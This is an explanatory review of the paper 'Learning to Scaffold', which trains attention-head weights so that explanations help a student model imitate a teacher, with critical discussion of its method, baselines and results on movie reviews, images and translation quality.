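# "Learning to Scaffold" by Fernandes, Treviso, Pruthi, Martins and Neubig: optimizing model explanations for teaching

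## Why judge an explanation by what a student learns from it?

Patrick Fernandes, Marcos Treviso, Danish Pruthi, André Martins and Graham Neubig presented *Learning to Scaffold* in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They score an explanation of a neural network's outputs by how much it helps a second model learn to imitate the network. They then use that score to train the procedure that produces the explanations. The title borrows a term from education research, where scaffolding means the support that a teacher gives a learner and later takes away.

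*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reprints a movie review in which the reviewer notes that newspaper critics found a film "unfunny and dreadfully boring", then objects that "they couldn't be more wrong". Suppose a trained model, the teacher, labels this review "positive". The student is a second model that learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, including its mistakes. An explainer is a procedure that takes the teacher and the review and returns an explanation of the output. Most explainers in this literature are attribution methods, which score the importance of each word (or each patch of an image).

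Five attribution methods recur. Three use gradients. The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and the gradient describes how the output would change if that vector shifted slightly. Gradient norm scores a word by the size of its gradient. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word's vector, so a score can be negative. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a blank reference input to the actual review and adds up the gradients along the way. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the review and fits a linear model to the outputs, using its coefficients as the scores. Averaged attention uses weights that the model already computes. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains many attention heads that spread weight over the words, and the method averages those weights.

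### Methods that disagree

Researchers offer all of these as measures of importance, but the methods pick out different words in the same review. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of words from seven methods, the five above plus DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a reference input back through the network) and layer conductance (which scores neurons in one layer and converts the scores to words). Of the 21 pairs of methods, 20 shared between 11% and 30% of their words. Two random selections would share 10% on average, so LIME and gradient × input, at 11%, overlapped about as much as chance. The remaining pair, integrated gradients and layer conductance, are mathematically related and shared 49%.

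Explanation methods still disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. They trace such conflicts to choices within each method, such as the reference input for integrated gradients or LIME's rule for which altered copies count as close to the original. Some of the differences have little to do with the model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on strings of periods and commas with random labels, so no symbol or position carried information. For one of their models, the plain gradient still favored the start of the text, and integrated gradients favored periods over commas.

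If every method rests on choices like these, we can't tell which one is correct until we specify what the explanation is for.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which are often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and in practice researchers measure it by how closely the explanation matches one a person would give. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. Human annotators of the review above marked "they couldn't be more wrong" and "this is one to see" as the telling passages, so an attribution that highlights those phrases is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the teacher relied on the words "enjoyable" and "good time". Jacovi and Goldberg warn of the danger with the example of a judge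 who consults a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. An explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome in that case.

Simulability (often spelled "simulatability") is how well a person or another model can predict a model's outputs. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed one test of it in 2017, called forward simulation, in which a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. This is practical because researchers can count correct predictions even though they have no true explanation of a neural network's output to compare against.

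The relation between simulability and faithfulness is less settled. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, report the view that simulability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictors are people or language models. Jacovi and Goldberg deny that a user's performance is any evidence about faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because they would know when to trust the model, even though the highlights don't reflect its reasoning. They could also predict the model's outputs rather well. On a yes-or-no question, for example, anyone who knows the right answer and knows that the model is wrong can work out the model's answer.

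### The teaching test

Pruthi, Neubig and colleagues designed a form of simulation that is harder to game. They illustrate it with graduate admissions. A prospective applicant studies past candidates' files and the committee's decisions, then tries to predict decisions on future files. If the committee also gives an informative reason for each past decision, the applicant should predict better. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" adds no information, so it should leave the predictions unchanged.

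With models in both roles, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The teacher labels a set of new reviews. The true labels play no part from here on.
2. An explainer marks the most important 10% of words in each review.
3. One student trains on the reviews and the teacher's labels alone.
4. Another student trains on the same reviews and labels plus the marked words.
5. Both students label unseen reviews without any explanations, and the experimenters count how often each agrees with the teacher.

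The score in the last step is the simulation accuracy

$$A(S,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbf{1}\{S(x)=T(x)\}\big],$$

where *S*(*x*) and *T*(*x*) are the labels that student and teacher give to input *x*, the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 when they differ, and the expectation is an average over the test inputs. The value of the explanations is the second student's accuracy minus the first's. Fernandes and colleagues call the second student's score scaffolded simulability.

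Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of training the student to use the marked words. Attention regularization adds a penalty during training that grows as the student's attention departs from the marked words. Multitask learning also trains the student to predict which words the explainer marked. In both cases, the trained student takes only the review as input, without the marks.

Before they compared attribution methods, they checked that the test responds to explanations known to be good. For a student trained on 600 movie reviews, attention regularization with passages that people had highlighted raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. The more highlights they removed at random, the lower the accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.72). The test also reflects how fast a student learns more than how much it finally knows. In a question-answering experiment, explanations added 7.9 points with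 250 training examples, 2.9 points with 4,000, and nothing with 16,000, since a student with enough labels can learn to imitate the teacher without explanations.

The teacher in the main comparison was BERT-base, a transformer from 2018, trained on IMDB movie reviews to 93.5% accuracy. The table gives simulation accuracy, in percent, for two of the students. One was another BERT-base, which used attention regularization. The other was a BiLSTM, an older kind of network without attention, which used multitask learning.

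| Words marked for the student | BERT-base, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 92.4 | 77.3 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 93.4 | 74.8 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 93.5 | 79.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 |
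| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 |

Attention helped both transformer students most under both ways of learning, usually followed closely by integrated gradients and layer conductance. LIME and the two simple gradient methods barely helped the BERT-base student. Attention improved the BiLSTM student's result by 7 points, but random words improved it by 4.7, so most of the gain came from the extra marking task rather than the choice of words.

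The order of the methods also depended on the student. Pruthi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation between the two ways of learning averaged 0.64 for the same student. Between different students, it averaged 0.65 under attention regularization and 0.47 under multitask learning. The average over all combinations was 0.52, which means that about three in four pairs of methods kept their order. The top of the ranking was more stable than the middle. Under multitask learning, DeepLIFT ranked second for BERT-large, a bigger version of the same student, but near the bottom for BERT-base.

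A different method, LIME, did best on two other common measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how the teacher's output changes when it receives only the marked words, and comprehensiveness measures how it changes when those words are removed. Pruthi and colleagues object that both measures give the teacher texts with missing words, unlike anything in its training data, and they note that LIME fits its scores to the same kind of text.

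"Learning to Scaffold" also tested people as students. Thirty crowdworkers each studied 40 reviews with the teacher's outputs and explanations, then predicted the teacher's outputs on 20 more. Accuracy was 69% with attention, 68% with LIME and 75% with random words, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With ten workers per group, the study could have detected only a large effect, so it neither supports nor refutes the ranking obtained with machine students.

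### Why the student loses the explanations

The student doesn't see explanations during the test because an explanation can reveal the teacher's output, even though people usually see explanations alongside predictions. Suppose an explainer marks the first word of a review whenever the teacher outputs "negative" and the second word whenever it outputs "positive". A student that sees the marks can match the teacher on every review without learning how the teacher tells good reviews from bad. Hase and Bansal (2020) faced a milder form of this problem with human participants in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. LIME reports a predicted probability along with its word scores, which nearly reveals the output, so they kept the explained examples separate from the test examples.

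The danger grows when the explainer itself learns, as an earlier paper by Treviso and Martins shows. *The Explanation Game* (2020) treats explanation as communication. A classifier labels a text, an explainer picks out a few words, and a "layperson" tries to recover the label from those words alone. The layperson can be a person or a simple linear model, and the score is the share of texts on which it succeeds. On IMDB reviews, with ten words per message, the linear model recovered the label 93% of the time from the words with the most attention, 86% from those with the highest gradient × input, and 67% from random words. Treviso and Martins also built classifiers whose attention uses sparsemax, a function Martins helped introduce in 2016 that gives most words a weight of exactly zero. The remaining words served as the explanation, and they worked about as well as the words with the most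 attention.

They then trained an explainer and a machine layperson together to maximize success. On movie reviews, explanations averaging fewer than three words let human readers recover the classifier's label 96.75% of the time, while no other method exceeded 89.25%. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the machine layperson succeeded 93.5% of the time but human readers only 58%, the worst human result of any method they tried. The gap suggests that the explainer and the machine layperson had settled on signals that meant little to anyone else.

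Treviso and Martins had foreseen this, so they barred the explainer from choosing stopwords (very common words such as "the") and hid the classifier's output from it most of the time. When they always gave the explainer the output, success on movie reviews rose to 99.92%, but the variety of words it chose collapsed. They concluded that the success rate alone does not capture the quality of an explanation. Fernandes and colleagues later wrote that explainers trained this way sometimes picked only punctuation or stopwords. For example, a period could stand for a positive review and a comma for a negative one.

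Such a code is useless in Pruthi and colleagues' test, because the student sees no marks when it is evaluated. They tried marking the first 10% of words in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. This code would earn a perfect score in *The Explanation Game*, but it lowered the accuracy of a BERT-base student trained on 1,000 reviews to 82.8%, from 91.5% with no explanations.

A poor explanation can still score well even when students don't see explanations at test time. An "explanation" that listed all of the teacher's internal weights would let a student imitate the teacher perfectly, so Pruthi and colleagues admit only formats that people can read, and they use students built differently from the teacher. A student's prior knowledge of the subject can also inflate the score. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used large language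 models as students, replaced the class names with neutral labels such as "Class_0", and gave explanations only in the learning phase. An explanation that merely attached the word "surgeon" to Class_0 beat every genuine concept-based method they tested, though it contained nothing about how the teacher reached its outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Pruthi and colleagues for using a model in place of a human student, but it supplies explanations at test time as well.

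By the end of 2020, Treviso and Martins had a trainable explainer, but it could cheat. Pruthi and colleagues had a test that resisted this kind of cheating but could only rank existing explainers. They ended their paper by suggesting that the explainer be trained on the student's test performance, perhaps starting with a simple reweighting of the teacher's attention heads. Two years later, Fernandes and colleagues did this with Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), which adjusts the explainer so that a student tested without explanations agrees with the teacher more often.

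## How does the method learn to explain?

Pruthi and colleagues could score an explainer only by training a student on its explanations and then testing the student. To train the explainer, Fernandes and colleagues also had to calculate how the score would change if the explanations changed slightly. The explanations affect the score only through what the student learns from them, so this calculation has to pass through the student's training. On a conference poster, Fernandes and colleagues describe the best student's dependence on the explainer as the "crucial insight".

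### Two nested problems

Student and explainer both learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a model's parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers a loss. A loss is a number that grows as the model does worse. For an input *x*, the student's loss is

$$L_{\text{student}}=L_{\text{sim}}\big(S_\theta(x),\,T(x)\big)+\beta\,L_{\text{expl}}\big(E_\psi(S_\theta,x),\,E_\phi(T,x)\big).$$

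Here *θ* stands for the student's parameters, and the first term measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. For a classifier, this term is the cross-entropy, which grows as the student gives less probability to the teacher's label. For a model that outputs a number, it is the squared difference.

The second term measures the mismatch between two explanations. One explains the teacher, using the parameters *φ* that SMaT learns. The other explains the student in the same format, using separate parameters *ψ*. The number *β* sets how much the mismatch counts. With *β* = 0, the student learns without explanations. Fernandes and colleagues set *β* to 5 for attention-based explanations and 0.2 for gradient-based ones, where smaller values worked better.

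Pruthi and colleagues marked the top 10% of words, but "Learning to Scaffold" uses a full set of word weights that sum to one as the explanation. The mismatch between two explanations is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when they are identical. Graded weights make it possible to train the explainer. Marking only the top words would provide no gradient, because a tiny change in the explainer usually leaves the top 10% the same.

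The student minimizes its loss on a training set. The explainer's parameters should make the resulting student agree with the teacher on other data, where the student sees no explanations:

$$\theta^*(\phi),\,\psi^*(\phi)=\arg\min_{\theta,\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{student}}\big],$$

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{other}}}\big[L_{\text{sim}}\big(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x),\,T(x)\big)\big].$$

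Here *θ*\*(*φ*) is the student we get by training with explainer *φ*. This is a bilevel problem, because the second line contains the solution to the first. The teacher appears in both lines but never changes. The second line uses the loss *L*<sub>sim</sub> instead of simulation accuracy because the loss changes with every small change in the student, not only when a label flips.

### One round of training

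An exact solution would require fully training a student for every candidate explainer. Finding the gradient through all of those training steps would take too much computation, so Fernandes and colleagues alternate between training the student and updating the teacher's explainer. Each round starts with a student *θ*<sub>0</sub>, its explainer *ψ*<sub>0</sub> and the teacher's explainer *φ*<sub>0</sub>.

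1. The student takes one ordinary step of size *η* on its training data: $\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{student}}(\theta_0,\psi_0,\phi_0)$. Its explainer takes a matching step from *ψ*<sub>0</sub> to *ψ*<sub>1</sub>.
2. The student takes a second, trial step: $\theta'(\phi)=\theta_1-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{student}}(\theta_1,\psi_1,\phi)$, with *φ* at its current value *φ*<sub>0</sub>.
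3. The teacher's explainer takes a step that would have made the trial student agree better with the teacher on the other data: $\phi_1=\phi_0-\eta_{\text{out}}\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{other}}(\theta'(\phi))$, where *L*<sub>other</sub> is the average of *L*<sub>sim</sub> on that data.
4. The next round starts from *θ*<sub>1</sub>, *ψ*<sub>1</sub> and *φ*<sub>1</sub>, without the trial step.

The trial step resembles the "pilot update" that Zhou, Xu and McAuley proposed in 2021 for distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Fernandes and colleagues found that the trial step made training more stable. They never reset the student, so the student and explainer develop together throughout training.

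### What moves the explainer

The explainer's gradient in step 3 follows from the chain rule. Treat *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *ψ*<sub>1</sub> as fixed and write out the trial step:

$$\theta'(\phi)=\theta_1-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{sim}}(\theta_1)-\eta\beta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{expl}}(\theta_1,\psi_1,\phi).$$

Only the last term contains *φ*. Let *g* be the gradient of *L*<sub>other</sub> with respect to the student's parameters at *θ*′. Then

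$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{other}}=-\eta\beta\,\Big(\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{expl}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\Big)^{\!\top} g=-\eta\beta\,\nabla_\phi\big[\,g\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{expl}}(\theta_1,\psi_1,\phi)\,\big],$$

with *g* constant in the last expression. The matrix of second derivatives has an entry for every pair of student and explainer parameters, but software can compute its product with *g* without ever building it.

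In the bracket, the vector *g* points in the direction that would worsen the student's agreement with the teacher on the other data, and the second vector points in the direction that would increase the mismatch between explanations. The update makes the two directions more alike, so a student that reduces the mismatch also improves that agreement. The whole update is multiplied by *β*, so the explainer learns nothing from an explanation that the student doesn't try to match.

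For example, suppose the student and the explainer have one parameter each, *θ* and *φ*. Let *θ*<sub>1</sub> = 0, the mismatch be ½(*θ* − *φ*)², and the loss on the other data be ½(*θ* − 1)², and assume the training labels contribute no gradient. With *η* = 0.1 and *β* = 5, the trial step moves the student's parameter from 0 to 0.5*φ*. If *φ* = 0.2, the result is 0.1, well below the ideal value of 1. The explainer's gradient is 0.5 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.45, so *φ* rises.

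The best *φ* for that single step is 2, which would take the student to 1. But a student trained to the end with *φ* = 2 would settle at 2, so the best value for complete training is 1. SMaT optimizes *φ* for only the next step, so its gradient initially points toward 2. This does no lasting harm in the toy case because the same student keeps training, and as *θ* approaches 1, the best *φ* for the next step also falls to 1. However, this student receives explanations fitted to its own position at each step, while a new student that learned from the final *φ* would not.

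### An explainer made of attention heads

These equations work for any explainer with adjustable parameters and a usable gradient. Fernandes and colleagues chose a simple one that reuses the teacher's attention. In each attention head, every word has two vectors, a query and a key. The product of word *i*'s query and word *j*'s key is a raw score for how much *i* attends to *j*. The explainer averages these scores over all *i*, so that each head *h* gives each word *j* one number, and then mixes the heads:

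$$s^h_j=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}q^h_i\cdot k^h_j,\qquad E_\phi(T,x)=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lambda_h\,s^h\Big),\qquad \lambda=\text{sparsemax}(\phi).$$

Here *L* is the number of words and *H* is the number of heads. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The learned parameters *φ* contain one score per head, and sparsemax turns these scores into the head weights *λ*.

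SMaT learns one weight per attention head, which makes 48 for the movie-review model (12 layers of 4 heads) and 144 for the translation model (12 layers of 12 heads). These weights are the same for every input, so SMaT learns which heads to use, and the attention of those heads determines which words are emphasized in a particular review. Training starts from equal weights, which make the explainer identical to averaged attention, one of the static explainers in the comparison. Researchers had previously averaged a layer's heads by convention or picked the head whose attention best matched human annotations, which SMaT does not need.

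### Sparsemax and the choice of heads

Martins and Astudillo (2016) introduced sparsemax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. It returns the set of non-negative weights summing to one that lies closest to the original scores. It subtracts a threshold *τ* from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with *τ* chosen so that the weights sum to one.

If three heads have scores (1.0, 0.6, −0.2), the threshold is (1.0 + 0.6 − 1) / 2 = 0.3, so the weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0). Softmax would give about (0.51, 0.34, 0.15) and keep all three heads. If the three heads assign raw scores of (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), respectively, to a three-word text, the explanation depends on how the explainer weights the heads.

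| Head weights | Word one | Word two | Word three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Softmax (0.51, 0.34, 0.15) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Sparsemax (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

With equal head weights, word three is the most important because the third head has the largest raw score. Sparsemax drops that head, which makes word one the most important. Word three still gets 0.16 because the final softmax gives every word a nonzero weight, even though sparsemax selects only a few heads.

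A head that drops out may never return. Martins and Astudillo show that the gradient of sparsemax is zero for every score below the threshold, so a dropped head's score stops changing. The gradients for the remaining heads sum to zero, so plain gradient descent, as in step 3, leaves the total of their scores unchanged. The threshold can therefore rise but not fall, and the dropped head stays out. With 48 equally weighted heads, a head drops out once its score has fallen by 1/48, or about 0.02. Small changes early in training, before the student has learned much, can therefore exclude a head for the rest of training. An optimizer that carries momentum from earlier steps could behave differently.

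Treviso (2023), in *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation*, found that all 12 heads in the first layer of the translation model kept some weight, and the others that did were spread over the middle and upper layers. He also compared each head's learned weight with how well that head alone matched human annotations of translation errors. Excluding the first layer, the rank correlation was about 0.25 to 0.31 for five of the six language pairs, but negative for English–Chinese. Including the first layer weakened the correlations, and several were close to zero or negative. The learned weights are therefore only a rough guide to which heads people would find convincing.

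### How much of the gain comes from sparsemax?

Fernandes and colleagues compared sparsemax with softmax, 1.5-entmax and no normalization on the translation task, in which the teacher rates the quality of machine translations. 1.5-entmax is a function between softmax and sparsemax that can also set weights to zero. They trained the students on 4,200 examples. The table gives the median correlation between the student's ratings and the teacher's across five students.

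| Explanations | Sparsemax | 1.5-entmax | Softmax | No normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .772 | .772 | .772 | .772 |
| Averaged attention, last layer | .772 | .781 | .770 | .777 |
| Averaged attention, all layers | .819 | .715 | .735 | .778 |
| Attention learned with SMaT | .863 | .716 | .744 | .800 |

Learned attention beats averaged attention over all layers in every column, by .044 with sparsemax but only .009 with softmax. Switching from softmax to sparsemax matters more. It raises the score for averaged attention over all layers from .735 to .819 without SMaT. That score is .047 above that of a student without explanations, about half of SMaT's .091 advantage. With softmax or 1.5-entmax, the student does worse with learned attention than with averaged attention from the last layer, and even worse than with no explanations.

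The results in the averaged-attention row probably vary because of the student's explainer. The teacher's explanations are the same in all three columns, since equal scores give equal weights under sparsemax, softmax and 1.5-entmax. But the student's explainer always learns its head weights, even when the teacher's explainer is static, and sparsemax lets it concentrate quickly on the student heads that can best match the teacher's explanation. In the last-layer row, the student's explainer has only 12 heads to choose from and the function makes little difference, which fits this account.

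Step size may also have favored sparsemax. The gradients that Martins and Astudillo derive imply that, at equal weights over 144 heads, a small change in a score moves a sparsemax weight 144 times as far as a softmax weight. The gradient reaching the scores is also 144 times as large, so a training step with the same step size moves the weights about 20,000 times as far. A softmax explainer's weights would barely change without a much larger step size, and the paper reports no such adjustment. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since 1.5-entmax did worse than softmax when all layers were used. The ablation supports sparsemax as the best choice in this setup, with one task and one training size, but doesn't establish why.

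In their main results, Fernandes and colleagues also used sparsemax for the student's explainer when testing averaged attention, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

### Which data, and which student?

The explainer needs data beyond the student's training set, and the paper is unclear about where this data comes from. In the published equations, Fernandes and colleagues label it "test", the same symbol they use for the held-out set on which they measure simulation accuracy. Taken literally, this would mean that the explainer learned from the test set, which would make SMaT's scores too high. The static explainers would not benefit in this way because they have no parameters to fit.

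A separate validation set seems more likely. Fernandes and colleagues split the original IMDB test set into a training set for students, a development set and a test set, and for images they set aside 5,000 training examples for validation. The paper's checklist refers readers to the public code for training details that the text omits. In the code's documentation, a function for training explainers takes a training set and a validation set but no test set. The code was last changed on 19 May 2022, months before the conference, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. However, a validation set often serves only to monitor training, and the documentation doesn't specify its role here.

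A proper validation set would still give SMaT some extra information. When a student learns from 500 reviews and a static explainer, its training signal comes from those reviews, but SMaT also uses the teacher's outputs on the validation reviews to shape the explanations. This information passes through 48 head weights, which limits how much can reach the student, though the weights can change at every step.

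It is also unclear whether the reported scores belong to the student that trained alongside the explainer or to a new one. The wording favors the first reading. Fernandes and colleagues write that they train the head weights "jointly with the student", and Treviso repeats the phrase in his thesis. The code's documentation gives a single command that trains "a student model AND an explainer". None of these sources mentions or rules out a second student that starts from scratch with the finished explainer.

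As in the toy case, a student that trains alongside the explainer receives help adapted to its own progress. If it then agrees better with the teacher, the improvement may come partly from the timing of the explanations and not from their final form, which is what a person would see. *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization* (2023) includes an experiment that separates the two effects in a related setting, where a weighting model learns how much each training example should count while the main language model trains. The main model had no advantage over a new language model trained with the final weighting fixed throughout. Another new model, trained with the successive weightings in random order, did worse. The equivalent experiment for SMaT would freeze the finished explainer and train new students on its explanations, as for a static explainer. Fernandes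 and colleagues report no such comparison.

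## Do the learned explanations beat standard attribution methods?

Fernandes and colleagues tested SMaT on movie reviews, photographs and machine translations. For each task they trained one teacher and then many students, some with SMaT's explanations, some with a static explainer's, and some with none. SMaT beat the static explainers clearly on movie reviews and narrowly on photographs. On translations, it did about as well as gradient norm, one of the simplest methods.

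### The experiments

The movie-review task resembles the one Pruthi and colleagues used, but uses a small ELECTRA model instead of BERT-base. The teacher was trained on 25,000 IMDB reviews and labeled 91% of the test reviews correctly. Its students trained on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 reviews that the teacher had not been trained on.

The photographs come from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories such as butterflies and televisions. The teacher is a vision transformer, which divides each image into square patches, so an explanation gives every patch a weight. The teacher classifies 89% of the test images correctly. Its students trained on 2,250, 4,500 or 9,000 images.

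In the translation task, the teacher takes a sentence and its machine translation as input and predicts the quality score that human experts gave the translation. The dataset, MLQE-PE, supplied 7,000 training examples for each of six language pairs. The teacher's predictions have a correlation of .63 with the experts' scores, but the students only have to match the teacher. The students trained on 2,100, 4,200 or 8,400 examples. For both photographs and translations, the students' examples came from the teacher's training set.

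The five static explainers are gradient norm, gradient × input, integrated gradients, attention averaged over all heads, and attention averaged over the last layer's heads. For every explainer and training size, Fernandes and colleagues trained five students with different random seeds and reported the median and interquartile range. With five students, that range normally runs from the second-lowest score to the second-highest. It shows how much students of one teacher differ, but not how much the results would change with another teacher.

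### Agreement with the teacher

The table gives the median agreement between student and teacher, as a percentage of test inputs for IMDB and CIFAR-100 and as a correlation for translation.

| Explanations | IMDB, 500 | IMDB, 1,000 | IMDB, 2,000 | CIFAR, 2,250 | CIFAR, 4,500 | CIFAR, 9,000 | Transl., 2,100 | Transl., 4,200 | Transl., 8,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.72 | 83.44 | 84.84 | 81.16 | 84.02 | 85.20 | .746 | .772 | .789 |
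| Gradient norm | 81.66 | 82.98 | 84.78 | 80.97 | 83.98 | 85.13 | .807 | .854 | .864 |
| Gradient × input | 84.83 | 81.15 | 83.84 | 80.93 | 83.99 | 85.33 | .685 | .692 | .714 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.99 | 81.79 | 84.20 | 80.22 | 83.44 | 84.99 | .669 | .709 | .704 |
| Averaged attention, all layers | 83.00 | 85.72 | 90.08 | 82.53 | 84.81 | 85.92 | .812 | .819 | .847 |
| Averaged attention, last layer | 80.91 | 83.15 | 91.47 | 82.34 | 84.65 | 85.31 | .749 | .772 | .780 |
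| SMaT | 91.48 | 92.56 | 92.84 | 83.09 | 85.42 | 85.96 | .816 | .863 | .856 |

On IMDB, SMaT beat the best static explainer by 6.7, 6.8 and 1.4 points, and the interquartile ranges never overlap. With 500 reviews, its explanations reduced the share of test reviews on which the student disagreed with the teacher from 18.3% to 8.5%. That student did as well as one trained on 2,000 reviews with last-layer attention. SMaT's lead narrows at 2,000 reviews because students taught with static attention improve more as reviews are added. Between 500 and 2,000 reviews, students with last-layer attention gained more than 10 points, while SMaT's students gained 1.4.

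SMaT's leads on CIFAR-100 are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.04 points. The first two are larger than the spread among students, but the third is not. Explanations of any kind made little difference here, since even students trained with SMaT's explanations scored only 0.8 to 1.9 points higher than students trained without explanations.

On translation, SMaT's median was .004 higher than averaged attention's at the smallest size and .010 higher than gradient norm's at the middle size. At the largest size, it was lower than gradient norm's, at .856 against .864. The interquartile ranges overlap in all three cases, so these differences don't establish which method is better. But SMaT was more dependable at the middle size. Its lower quartile was .841, while gradient norm's was .712, which means about two of gradient norm's five students did worse than a typical student without explanations.

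The comparison with averaged attention over all layers is the most direct test of what the learned head weights add, because SMaT starts from those same averaged scores and both explainers use the same format, penalty weight and kind of student. Learning the weights added 8.5, 6.8 and 2.8 points on IMDB. On CIFAR-100, averaged attention was the best static explainer, so the gains equal the leads given above. On translation, the correlation rose by .004, .044 and .009. The learned weights helped in every column, although the gain was tiny in three of the nine.

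### Gradient norm on translation

In the paper's table of translation results, gradient norm raised the student's correlation with the teacher by .061, .082 and .075, and only the other two gradient methods lowered it, although Fernandes and colleagues write in their discussion that the gradient-based explainers "always degrade simulability".

The sentence seems to be left over from an earlier draft. It was true in a preprint, where Fernandes and colleagues tested only four static explainers, without gradient norm. They later added gradient norm but kept the sentence, and Treviso repeats it in his thesis. In the preprint, SMaT also beat every static explainer on translation at every size. After one more baseline was added, it no longer did, so how strong SMaT looks depends a good deal on the choice of baselines.

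Fernandes and colleagues attribute gradient norm's higher median at 8,400 examples to chance in drawing the students' training examples, which could leave some language pairs overrepresented. They suggest this may also be why SMaT did slightly worse with 8,400 examples than with 4,200. Chance could easily account for a gap of .008. Language imbalance is a less likely cause, because a random draw of 8,400 examples from 42,000 would contain about 1,400 from each pair, with a standard deviation of about 31, or 2%. The relative imbalance would also be smaller at this size than at the other two. But chance in one draw can't explain why gradient norm beat the student without explanations by a wide margin at all three sizes.

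### Agreement with people

Fernandes and colleagues also measured plausibility. For movie reviews, they used a separate dataset in which people had highlighted the passages that justify each label. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a highlighted word gets a higher score than an unhighlighted one, so .50 is chance and 1 is perfect. For translation, they used only translations with errors and checked whether the explanations gave high scores to the words annotators had marked in both the source sentence and the translation.

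| Explainer | Movie reviews | Source sentence | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | .65 | .67 | .59 |
| Gradient × input | .51 | .61 | .54 |
| Integrated gradients | .53 | .62 | .53 |
| Averaged attention, all layers | .68 | .62 | .59 |
| Averaged attention, last layer | .61 | .54 | .50 |
| SMaT | .73 | .66 | .60 |
| Best single layer, chosen with human labels | .75 | .65 | .65 |
| Best single head, chosen with human labels | .75 | .67 | .66 |

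"Learning to Scaffold" chose the best layer and the best head by scoring every one against the human labels, so these rows show roughly what a user could achieve by searching with annotations. On movie reviews, SMaT came within .02 of that without any human labels and beat the best static explainer by .05. The SMaT figure comes from one explainer, the one trained with the median student on 1,000 reviews, and has no range.

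On translation, SMaT and the best static explainer have nearly equal overall scores. Across twelve comparisons (six language pairs with two sides each), SMaT led in one, tied in five and trailed in six to two decimals, never by more than .04. It also missed some attention heads that matched the annotators much better than its own explanations did. For translations from Nepali into English, one head reached an AUC of .69 on the English side, compared with .54 for SMaT.

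No one had annotated CIFAR-100 in this way, so three volunteers instead ranked four explanations for each image by how well they matched the way the volunteers would explain a similar decision themselves. The explanations appeared in random order, without the methods' names. Fernandes and colleagues converted the rankings to ratings with TrueSkill, a system that estimates game players' skill from their results. SMaT came first with 4.3, followed by averaged attention (0.7), then integrated gradients (−2.1) and gradient × input (−2.7), which were too close to separate.

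The three volunteers were graduates and graduate students whom the researchers knew. Fernandes and colleagues argue that bias is unlikely because the explanations weren't labeled by method, but a volunteer who knew the project could still recognize the look of an attention map. The researchers also don't report how many images the volunteers ranked, and they left gradient norm out of the study. The result is good evidence that these three people preferred SMaT's maps to the other three kinds, but it gives little idea of what a wider group would prefer.

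### Is simulability a proxy for plausibility?

Fernandes and colleagues conclude from the movie-review results that scaffolded simulability is "a good proxy for plausibility". If so, the explainers that teach best should also be the ones people find most convincing. The rank correlation between the six explainers' simulability and their AUC, calculated from the two IMDB tables, is about .26 with 500 training reviews, .94 with 1,000 and .83 with 2,000.

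All three correlations use the same AUC scores, because these are available for only one SMaT explainer. With six explainers, a correlation must reach about .89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the second of the three does. SMaT ranks first on both measures at every size, which raises all three correlations. Among the five static explainers alone, the correlations are −.30, .90 and .70.

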